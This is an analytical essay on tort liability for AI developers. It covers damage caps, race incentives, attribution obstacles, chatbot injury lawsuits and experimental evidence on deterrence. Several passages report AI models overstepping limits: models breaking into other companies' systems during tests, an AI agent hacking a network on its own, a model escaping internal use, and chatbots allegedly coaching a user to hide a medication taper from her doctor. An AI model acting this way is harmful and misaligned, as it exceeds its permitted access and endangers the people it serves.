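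Only some developers are judgment-proof, but Trout thinks the race distorts the behaviour of all of them. His thought experiment about Altman and Musk holding $20 billion in cash is meant to show this. The standard model of a judgment-proof company counts only the money it has now and ignores future profits and anything its leaders want besides money. For a startup burning through its funding, the most vivid danger is falling behind, since investors may then leave and force a sale, while a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster is much less vivid.

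His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks includes reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. This is decent evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show the cause. Developers who cared a great deal about damages would also neglect catastrophic risks if they expected to pay very little.

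Trout's conclusion also applies best to smaller accidents. He chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a disaster costing $1 trillion would make far more of these companies judgment-proof. His point about the leaders' beliefs could count against his conclusion as well as for it. He notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to slow down if rivals will too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case.

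Trout's employer, an AI insurance company, could benefit from his conclusion that developers should have to insure against catastrophes, but he gives up the standard argument for compulsory insurance, that companies can't pay. His scheme relies on insurers demanding minimum safeguards, which even an executive who didn't care about the premium would have to meet to get coverage. The scheme could therefore work even if the deterrence premise were mostly false.

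### The cost of a month's delay

Adding a delay to the earlier worked example shows when Trout would be right. In that example, the accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, and extra testing was worth $400 million a year to a fully liable developer and $155 million to one whose liability was capped at $1 billion.

Suppose the testing costs $50 million and delays the developer by a month in a race where being first is worth $100 billion. If a lead affects the odds as much as in Gan's model, a developer that is level with two rivals lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7% by waiting a month. That is an expected loss of about $1.65 billion, which brings the total cost of testing to about $1.7 billion. The developer skips the testing with or without a cap on liability.

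The answer changes if the accident is more likely. A fully liable developer does the testing if the yearly chance of an accident is above about 4%. The cap raises that threshold to about 11%, so it prevents the testing when the chance is between those figures.

Both thresholds are lower in a weaker race. If rivals were so far behind that a month's delay cost only $200 million, a developer with full liability would start testing at a risk of about 0.6% a year, and one with capped liability at about 1.6%. The cap would then matter at the original 1% risk, because only the developer with full liability would test. The $100 billion prize is an invented figure, and a developer that can test while it finishes the model may lose no time.

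Holding the rivals liable too doesn't help much. If all three labs did the testing, any of them could still gain a month on the others by skipping it, and that month would still be worth about $1.7 billion. Liability gives each lab a reason to be careful, but unlike a common rule, it doesn't stop a lab from profiting by being less careful than the others.

### Everyday errors and the price of access

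For everyday errors, there may be no race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Errors like bad legal advice or toxic replies cost the businesses money. More safety training makes these errors rarer, and both the developer and the businesses can pay for it. The developer has a reason to pay even if nobody can sue it, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. But it may spend too little, since it doesn't get all of the benefit.

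Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well, which has two opposite effects. The developer has a reason to do more safety training, because more training would now save it money. But liability also makes the business less profitable, so the developer has less to protect. Safety investment rises or falls with the profit margin that would remain if the model were perfectly trained, multiplied by the accident costs that more training could remove.

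Suppose the margin is 0.50 and the avoidable cost is 0.02, both as fractions of the highest price a customer would pay. Their product is 0.010. New liability that adds 0.02 of avoidable cost and 0.05 of unavoidable cost changes the product to 0.45 × 0.04, or 0.018, so safety investment rises. If it instead adds 0.001 of avoidable cost and 0.10 of unavoidable cost, the product is 0.40 × 0.021, or 0.0084, and investment falls. In this model, damages improve safety only when they are mainly for errors that the developer knows how to prevent. Raising fines for accidents has the same two effects.

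If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the developer, safety doesn't change. The developer raises its access fee to cover the cost, and everyone's profits stay the same. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to void contracts that shift a developer's losses to its customers may therefore do little for safety between companies that can bargain. This result depends on the two sides negotiating over safety as well as price. It also doesn't apply to strangers whose losses nobody currently pays, because liability to them would be a new cost.

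Tsoy restricts all of this to small errors that become predictably rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also has no prize for arriving first. When Tsoy adds competing developers, fees fall and safety investment stays about the same.

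## Causation and attribution: how often a harm would become a payment

Most of the calculations so far assume that a developer pays whenever its model does harm. In practice a victim has to get past several obstacles before being paid.

1. Someone has to notice that AI was involved.
2. The victim has to trace the harm to a particular developer's model.
3. The law has to recognise the kind of loss the victim suffered.
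4. The victim has to prove breach (a lack of reasonable care) or, under product liability, a defect.
5. The victim has to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the breach.
6. If a criminal did the harm, the court has to find that the developer should have foreseen it.
7. The developer's defences have to fail, whether they rest on a statute, free speech or a contract.
8. The developer has to have enough money to pay.

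If a claim had an 80% chance of getting past each of eight independent obstacles, it would have a 17% chance of getting past all of them. The 80% is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real odds for AI. The real obstacles also aren't independent. As Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), judges who see strong evidence of carelessness often accept weaker evidence about causation.

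### A user harmed by a chatbot's advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose of seizure medicine. Her parents' lawsuit claims that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day schedule for stopping the medicine and told her not to mention it to her doctor. The family has yet to prove these claims, and OpenAI had not answered the complaint when IBTimes UK reported the case in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

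The first few obstacles are easy to clear in a case like this. Chat records can show which model a user consulted and what it wrote, and the law compensates families for deaths. Other losses are harder to recover. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a faulty AI sales agent might get nothing. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed gambling addiction claims against DraftKings because product liability there requires a physical injury.

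To prove breach, Wan's parents point to OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, which makes the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026) reports that four other families allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against aiding a suicide. If a court agrees, the violation could itself establish carelessness.

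Ramakrishnan doesn't share Weil's worry that victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer skipped. He argues that a court can find it careless to release a model at all if the remaining risk is too large. He also found no AI developer that defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable. Each one claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, answered a suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine by saying that the model had passed its mental health tests.

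Causation is harder, because the family must show that the developer's carelessness caused the death, not only that the chatbot did. If the carelessness was too little testing, the family has to show that more testing would have led the company to change the model or hold it back. Showing that the chatbot caused the harm can also be difficult. The Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says the chatbot's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, so he may have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many things influence a person's decision to die by suicide. OpenAI, for example, has alleged that Raine was already mentally ill.

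Ramakrishnan expects courts to help such plaintiffs, as they have before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

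If the family's case is good enough, the company may settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement, often after years. A settlement pays the family without creating a precedent, so the next family has to argue the same points. Overall, the chance of some payment in a case like Wan's is probably well above 20%.

### An attack that several models could have aided

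If a criminal gang shuts down a hospital network using malicious code that AI helped to write, the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about people whose bank logins are stolen.

Suppose the police seize the gang's computers and find that it used two commercial models and one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The commercial developers may have logs of the gang's requests. The open-weight developer has none, because the gang ran the model itself. Each of the three companies can argue that the gang would have succeeded with the other two models. If all three are right, none of them caused the harm under the ordinary test of causation.

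Ramakrishnan points out that victims will find it harder to link an attack to a model whose weights are public than to one that customers reach through the developer's own servers. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has one reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier way to release a model, although a jury might find that decision negligent in itself.

Product liability may not cover the attack, since it applies only to products that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks it would almost certainly not cover an open-weight release without a commercial motive. It also wouldn't cover a stolen model, or one that escaped while its developer was still using it internally. Negligence law covers all three cases, but it might not cover all of the victims' losses. The hospital and its patients could sue over injuries or destroyed equipment, but businesses that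 lost income while the network was down might have no claim. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of harm could therefore leave its victims with valid claims to only a small part of it.

The gang's crime could also defeat the claim, as shooters' crimes have in some suits against gun makers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", which is most likely after a disaster.

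If an AI agent breaks into a network by itself, there may be no criminal to blame, but the victim still has to find the right defendant. According to Techdirt, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that under the American hacking law a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. Deciding which person is the hard part. Tracing can be easier if the developer discloses the break-in, as Anthropic did that summer after its models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

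The chance of payment for the hospital attack is probably well below 20%, and it could be close to zero if the gang used only the open-weight model.

### What courts had decided by late 2026

FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The rulings so far on injuries from chatbots came before any trial. They decide which claims can go forward and don't settle whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

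The leading case on free speech is the wrongful death suit over the 14-year-old Character.AI user. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the company argued the First Amendment barred all private tort claims over what its chatbots wrote. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

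Another court could decide differently. FIRE, a free speech organisation, cites a case in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book aren't a product and worried that the threat of liability would silence authors. Another appeals court rejected a mother's claim that Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide. AEI expects that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most of these tort claims will fail unless the plaintiff can meet the demanding test for incitement to violence.

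A ruling like that would matter more for claims over bad advice than for claims over an AI agent that breaks into a computer. FIRE itself accepts that the First Amendment may not apply in the same way to everything an AI system does. Such a ruling also would not end defamation suits, because defamation law already deals with speech. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot allegedly spread.

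Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and lawyers disagree about what Judge Conway decided. Ramakrishnan reads her order as holding that a chatbot is a product, while *The Listener's First Amendment* says she only treated it as one for that motion. A California court is now handling twelve ChatGPT cases together, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, the families lose their product liability claims but can still sue for negligence.

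Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. It fits chatbots badly because the chatbot writes the content. In *Bouck*, a court allowed claims that a social media platform's generative AI tools made it a "creator" of unlawful content, although Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. The judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the child whatever content it showed, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal, which could also affect the AI cases.

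Courts have said less about crimes that a chatbot may have encouraged. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in it. OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026), and later that it isn't responsible for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). On 25 November it was still asking the court to dismiss the suits (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

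A single conversation can also raise separate questions of causation for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and both estates sued. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

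### The worked example with a 20% chance of payment

In the earlier example, extra testing would halve a developer's 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. If the victims have only a 20% chance of collecting and damages are uncapped, the developer expects an accident to cost it $10 billion in damages and $30 billion in lost business. The testing is then worth 0.5% of $40 billion, or $200 million a year. A $1 billion cap would lower the expected damages to $200 million and the value of the testing to $151 million a year.

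| Chance that victims collect | Value of testing without a cap | Value with a $1bn cap | Testing costs at which the cap changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400m | $155m | $155m to $400m |
| 50% | $275m | $152m | $152m to $275m |
| 20% | $200m | $151m | $151m to $200m |
| 0% | $150m | $150m | None |

Weak attribution lowers the value of testing more than the cap does here. It takes away $200 million even without a cap, and adding the cap takes away another $49 million. If victims would rarely win, as someone defending a cap might argue, the cap would probably do little extra harm, but liability also wasn't doing much to prevent the accident in the first place. The developer would also gain less from the cap, saving $98 million a year in expected damages instead of $490 million.

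These figures assume that customers leave whether or not the victims collect damages. That is reasonable if the victims lose on a point of law after the public has read about the accident. But if they lose because nobody can trace the attack, customers have no reason to leave. If the lawsuits and the loss of business both depend on the same 20% chance of tracing it, the testing is worth $80 million without a cap and $31 million with one. The cap then changes the developer's decision when testing costs between those two amounts. That range is still $49 million wide, but it covers much cheaper precautions.

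Attribution could also improve after a cap becomes law, as investigators learn to trace attacks and courts settle the open questions. In the original example, every ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of payment widens the range by about $25 million, so a cap that looks harmless in 2026 might matter much more in 2036.

The chance of payment is zero for the worst disasters, because nobody could sue or collect if an AI system killed most people or destroyed the courts. Liability would therefore give a developer no incentive to prevent such a disaster, with or without a cap.

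### Ways to raise the chance of payment

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence cases. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The doctrine would help families who can't find an expert witness. Experts may be hard to find because many used to work for the developers, and some probably still hold shares in them. But the doctrine would help less when a model does exactly what a criminal asks, and it wouldn't show which of several models the criminal used.

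Free speech advocates would object that developers can't check every answer in advance and would therefore stop their models from discussing whole subjects. FIRE expects any broad liability to have this effect, probably starting with practical topics such as health and home repairs.

Weil would go further and make developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a company that couldn't pay for a disaster less reason to be careful than negligence does, as in Shavell's model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, while a better one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk. Under strict liability, the better programme saves the developer 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, which doesn't cover the extra $40 million. Under negligence, the better programme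 could save the full $50 million of expected damages (1% of $5 billion) if it would persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. If the developer had a 20% chance of having to pay for the harm, however, those savings would fall to $5 million and $10 million, and it wouldn't buy the better programme under either rule.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill moves some of the burden of proof to the developer. If someone else has modified the model, the developer has to prove that the modification was substantial and caused the harm. The developer also has to keep test results and logs for six years, and if it can't produce them, a court may presume that the model was defective. These rules wouldn't identify the model behind an attack, and an open-weight developer has no logs of how others use its model. The bill doesn't excuse a developer for modifications it should have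 known the release would make possible, so it might discourage open releases, including ones that help people defend their systems.

The bill also makes everyone in a model's supply chain jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company that has the money. This helps when a small company that built an app can't pay. It doesn't help the hospital, because the three models came from rival companies with separate supply chains. Joint liability can also make the richest company pay most of the damages even when it wasn't the most careless, although it could try to recover part of the money from the others.

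Courts have occasionally divided liability among competing manufacturers. When victims of DES, a drug given to pregnant women, couldn't tell which company had made the pills, a California court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. If AI developers had to share the cost of untraceable attacks this way, a company with 30% of the market would save only 30 cents for each dollar of harm that its own precautions prevented. Market share is also a poor measure of blame, since AI models have different safeguards, and a court would have to guess how much people use an open-weight model.

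Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer failed to discover and disclose the harm, or failed to hire independent investigators. This is partly meant to offset the way liability can discourage companies from studying their own risks. But the extra damages apply only after a victim wins, so a developer that successfully hides a harm still pays nothing.

If only one harm in five leads to payment, courts could in theory restore full deterrence by multiplying damages by five. A large company could pay the resulting $500 million for a $100 million accident, but the $250 billion owed for the $50 billion accident would bankrupt most developers. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would avoid this problem by charging developers for the risk of a disaster before it happens. They could in principle deter even a disaster that would destroy the courts.

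But near misses are hard to attribute too. They may do little visible harm, so victims have less reason to investigate or sue, and the developer may be the only one who knows how close its model came to causing a disaster. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others' safety, and even a careful developer can have a near miss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times actual damages will be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that would limit the award to roughly $90 million, far less than Weil's scheme would need to reflect the risk of a $50 billion disaster.

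## Experiments, surveys and interviews: how people and managers respond to liability

In Shavell's model, someone who never has to pay for harming others spends nothing on preventing the harm. Economists can test this by giving people real money and letting them spend some of it to reduce the risk that they harm a stranger.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, tested liability rules in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. The students first earned their starting money by adding up numbers, so that they would think of it as their own. The experimenters then paired each "injurer" with a "victim" who could do nothing. The injurer had 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's money, and the injurer could lower that chance to 1%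 by paying one token. Everyone chose as if they were the injurer and only learned their real role afterwards.

Some students faced no liability, some strict liability, and some a negligence rule that counted buying the precaution as reasonable care. A purely selfish player would never buy the precaution without liability and would always buy it under either liability rule. The students bought it 50% of the time with no liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules could easily be chance, but the difference between either rule and no liability probably isn't.

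Liability changed behaviour, but by less than a quarter as much as the model predicts, mainly because many students bought the precaution to protect strangers even when they weren't liable. Students who described themselves as more selfish bought it less often when they weren't liable, but selfishness made no clear difference when they were. Liability seems to have mostly affected students who wouldn't otherwise have bought the precaution.

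### Limited assets and shared blame

Angelova and colleagues also tested what happens when the injurer can't pay in full. In half of the sessions the victim had 30 tokens, which the injurer could always repay, and in the other half the victim had 50, which the injurer never could. Under strict liability, students bought the precaution 68% of the time when the injurer could repay in full and 64% when the injurer couldn't. Under negligence, the figures were 69% and 72%. Neither difference is significant.

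This result is weak evidence for or against liability caps. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth its one-token price if the injurer has at least 25 tokens to lose, because it cuts the chance of that loss by four percentage points. The injurers always had at least 35 tokens. They had more to lose when the victim owned 50 tokens than when the victim owned 30, because in the second case they could never owe more than 30. The model therefore predicted no change in precaution, and there was none. A cap of 15 tokens would have tested the effect of caps, because the precaution would no longer have been worth its price.

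An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), had no participants playing victims and let players choose how much care to take over 35 rounds. As Angelova and colleagues summarise it, players under negligence consistently kept to the legal standard, as long as it wasn't set far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the later ones. People may find it easier to follow a stated standard than to keep responding to the risk of paying for a rare accident. Frontier developers have few settled standards to follow, so negligence might not work as well for them as it did in the laboratory.

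In experiments with over 200 people, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021, *Incentivized Torts*) found that people who share liability as a group can be just as likely to do harm as people who face no liability. Group liability could even encourage people to act with as many other wrongdoers as possible. Proposals to divide the cost of an untraceable cyberattack among all the developers whose models could have helped could weaken deterrence in the same way.

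Liability might also work by making clear what people owe each other. *Laws and Norms*, an experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, included a weakly enforced version of each liability rule, in which the expected payment was too small to deter a selfish player. A later version of the paper, *Law and Norms*, reports that players gave more weight to other people's losses once a rule existed, whether or not it was strong enough to deter. If companies behaved the same way, a capped rule would still have some effect, since the developer would be legally responsible for the harm. But a company may not feel responsible in the way that a student in an experiment does.

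### What law students say they would do

*Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) found that the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect on law students' stated willingness to take risks, while the threat of criminal punishment greatly reduced it. The study surveyed over 700 first-year students, most of whom had not yet finished their first torts class. Each student read about risky activities, such as lending a boat to house guests without life jackets, and rated how likely they were to do them. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of four versions of the law: no legal consequences, a possible criminal fine, a possible lawsuit, or no description of the law.

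Law professor John Goldberg, reviewing the study for Jotwell in 2013, objected to its wording. Students in the lawsuit group read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, but that they might have to pay for any injury. Goldberg thought this could sound like permission to take the risk for a fee, whereas negligence law forbids carelessness. The comparison with criminal law is also uneven, since the survey described the criminal fine as significant but didn't say how large the damages might be.

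Unlike the students in Jena, these students had no money at stake and didn't know the odds of an accident, which may explain why liability worked in only one of the two studies. Goldberg's objection matters for catastrophes too, because economists often treat damages as this kind of fee. If a fee alone has little effect on people, the premise that liability deters depends more on the disgrace of having broken a rule, which a cap on payments wouldn't remove.

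### The 2026 AI race experiment

None of these experiments gives players a rival, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one other player. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

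Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more straight away. A player who chose it against a safe rival got 2.4 units and the rival got 0.6, while two safe players got 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

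A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, and losers faced none. Like damages, the setback falls only on the player who took the risk. It differs from damages in that players who chose Unsafe but lost the race are not penalized, and nobody is compensated because the game has no victims.

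Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. They chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. Players' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, so raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% seems to have reduced unsafe play by about eight percentage points. (One figure caption in the paper shows the opposite, but the averages are clear.) The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant in the regressions that control for players' age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The 10% group also mostly played months after the others, and 69% of its members were South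 African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The game's payoffs may help explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even at 90%, a player who was sure that the rival would always choose Unsafe did slightly better by doing the same, because always playing safe would bring only about 5 units. If players had to commit to one policy, both always playing safe and always playing unsafe would be stable outcomes at 60% and at 90%. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle range, in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

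### Responding to a rival

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These findings are exploratory, so they are more likely than predicted results to be accidents of this sample.

The clearest pattern is that players copied unsafe rivals. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this may reflect pairs that were reckless from the start. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance.

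The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being ahead if anything made the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that fear of falling behind leads people to take risks, though that is plausible.

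The experiment also can't show that competition matters more than private risk, because every player was in the same race. To compare the two, the researchers would need to vary the prize, or have some people play without a rival. They list liability among the things that future experiments should test. (Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, though the results don't obviously help its case for more AI liability.)

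### What games can't show about companies

Players in these games decide alone, within minutes, over a few pounds or euros, whereas a frontier developer decides over weeks, with lawyers and a board, about billions of dollars. Angelova and colleagues warn that one person's attitude to risk doesn't translate directly into a company's.

Using students as subjects could bias the results in either direction. A company might respond more to liability than a student does, because it employs people to work out what an accident would cost and is less likely to protect strangers out of kindness. It might respond less, because the manager who approves a release won't personally pay the damages and may have left before a court awards them. The experimenters also tell players the exact odds of an accident, and accidents are common enough that players can expect to see them. In the Jena experiment, about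 one careless player in four would have an accident in five rounds. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and a company could be careless for many years without causing one.

### What managers report

Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence about companies, though they depend on managers describing their own motives honestly. In *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter of RAND, an American research institute, reported interviews with safety officials at large manufacturers. They concluded that product liability influenced design more than other outside pressures, including regulation. But designers learned only that they should be careful or be sued, not how careful to be. A verdict could arrive years after the design decision, and juries were inconsistent. This fits Kornhauser and Schotter's finding that people respond more steadily to a clear standard.

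The Conference Board, a business research group, ran two surveys that gave different impressions. In 1987, risk managers at large companies mostly reported that liability had little effect on revenue or market share. Where it did matter, they said, it had led to safer products and clearer warnings. In 1988, many chief executives said they had withdrawn products or cancelled new ones because of liability. Business groups were then lobbying for limits on lawsuits, so executives had a reason to emphasise the damage, while risk managers had a reason to emphasise improvements that justified their jobs. Both groups nonetheless said their companies had responded, some by taking more precautions and some by reducing their activity. Their experience was mostly of ordinary product injuries, which bring a steady flow of claims, so the surveys are weaker evidence of how companies respond to the risk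 of disasters that have never happened.

Ramakrishnan thinks the form of liability affects who wins arguments inside an AI company. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell the company's leaders that better testing might save them from bankruptcy by persuading a jury that they were careful. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and Ramakrishnan expects businesspeople and programmers to make more of the decisions without the lawyers. This is a prediction, but it suggests one way liability could matter even when the chief executive is thinking mainly about the race.

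A lawsuit can't change decisions if the people who make them don't hear about it. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found that most police departments made little effort to learn from suits against their own officers. The few that studied these suits discovered misconduct that complaints and officers' reports had missed. Hospitals made more effort, and many of the safety and risk staff she surveyed used malpractice claims to find errors that employees hadn't reported.

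This kind of learning depends more on how many suits there are, and what they reveal, than on the largest possible payment, so capping liability at several billion dollars would leave it mostly intact. A developer could still learn from families' suits over a chatbot how its model fails with suicidal users. But companies can't learn from lawsuits about a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

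### Writing less down

Fear of lawsuits can also stop a company from learning. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). In the United States, attorney-client privilege usually lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers secret in court. After a cyber breach, companies therefore often have lawyers hire and direct the investigators, hoping the privilege will also cover the findings.

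According to the interviews, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client, and restricted who in the company could see the conclusions. Some investigators wrote no final report. Trout described this practice among lawyers provided by insurers.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability could have a similar effect on AI developers. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for dangers in their products, since bad news scares customers. Lawsuits give them another reason, because internal tests can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. Tests can also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer products can force companies to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, though he notes that California and New York have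 passed laws requiring safety protocols for some catastrophic risks. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because outsiders know little about the risks, so society depends on developers to discover them.

His argument draws on lawsuits over toxic substances. One of several replies, which he accepts, is that a company can use its testing as evidence of care, as OpenAI did when the Raine family sued. But this evidence helps only if the tests went well or the company acted on the results.

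Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would rather hide. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits have helped trigger car recalls. The complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges that Altman moved up a model's launch to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. These claims are unproven, but people outside the company can now debate them.

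A third reply is that strict liability would make it safer for developers to keep records, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness and internal documents would matter less. Ramakrishnan doubts this. Evidence of carelessness would still lead juries to award more money, and evidence that a model caused harm would become more dangerous to the developer, since causation would be most of what a victim had to prove.

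The law could also punish ignorance directly. The Future of Life Institute's bill would do this when a developer can't produce its test records. Ramakrishnan suggests making executives personally liable after a catastrophe if they hadn't hired independent investigators. He still expects liability to discourage investigation on balance, and wants a legal duty to investigate risks, with outsiders checking that companies comply.

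If Ramakrishnan is right, a cap could sometimes make a developer test more. In the earlier example, testing halves a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident that would also cost the developer $30 billion in business. Suppose that victims have a 20% chance of collecting if the developer doesn't test, but a 50% chance if it does, because the tests leave a paper trail. With full liability, testing raises expected damages from $100 million a year to $125 million, even though accidents become half as likely. Testing is still worth doing because it saves $150 million a year in expected lost business, but the higher damages reduce its value to $125 million. With a $1 billion cap, the paper trail adds almost nothing to expected damages, and testing is worth about $150 million a year.

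This only happens if testing more than doubles the victims' chance of collecting. If the chance stays the same, the cap makes testing less valuable, as before. If careful testing persuades juries that the developer did nothing wrong, the cap reduces the value of testing even more.

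## Changes in the law of medicine, products and aviation

A natural experiment is a change, often in the law, that affects some people or firms but not similar others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Unlike surveys and laboratory games, natural experiments can show what people and firms do when their real liability changes.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a state caps malpractice damages and its rate of infections after surgery then falls from 10 per thousand operations to 9, while the rate in similar states without a cap falls from 10 to 7. The cap may have caused two extra infections per thousand operations. The method assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend if none had passed a cap, but legislatures don't pass caps at random. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) point out in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*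 that states have tended to change their malpractice laws when they thought the risk of lawsuits had risen sharply. States with caps may therefore have been changing in other ways too.

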